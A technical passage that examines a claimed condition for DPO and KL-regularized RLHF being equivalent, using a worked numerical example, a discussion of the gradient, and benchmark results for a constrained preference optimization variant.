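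### Conditions for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition. They claim that DPO and KL-regularized reinforcement learning optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every recorded pair satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

This condition means that the tilted policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It can fail if the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response.

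However, the equivalence doesn't need this condition, because DPO's derivation uses an algebraic identity that holds whichever response the tilted policy favors. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the preferred response is one unit better, and the reference policy makes it 20 times less likely than the rejected response. The tilted policy improves its odds by a factor of 2.7, leaving it 7.4 times less likely. Raters prefer it 73% of the time, and DPO fits that rate by improving the odds by the same factor. Both methods therefore arrive at the same policy, even though the condition fails.

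Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to correct such pairs. But the policy equals the reference policy at the start of training, so every pair has a weight of one half in the gradient, however unlikely its preferred response is. The weight then falls as the policy improves on the reference policy, which is how DPO approaches its target.

The condition does reveal a limitation of both methods, since neither guarantees that a preferred response becomes more likely than a rejected one. This isn't always a fault. A preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer may be far less likely just because each extra token multiplies in another probability. The policy can still write good long answers most of the time, because there are many more of them than short ones.

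The equivalence depends on stronger assumptions: Bradley-Terry labels, comparisons that cover every response the reference policy can produce, networks that can represent the solution, and exact optimization. The three-response example violates the coverage assumption, and in Shi and colleagues' analysis, the methods differ when the networks can't represent the solution. The methods can also differ because data is finite. If every label for a pair favors the same response, DPO's loss has no finite minimum, whereas reinforcement learning with a bounded reward still has a finite optimum.

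Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds a margin to DPO's target so that preferred responses become more likely in absolute terms. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with this method won 26.6% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO, and scored 32.6% on ArenaHard, compared with 28.9% for DPO. These gains may show that a larger margin is useful, but they don't test the claimed condition, because a larger margin could also help on pairs that already satisfy it.
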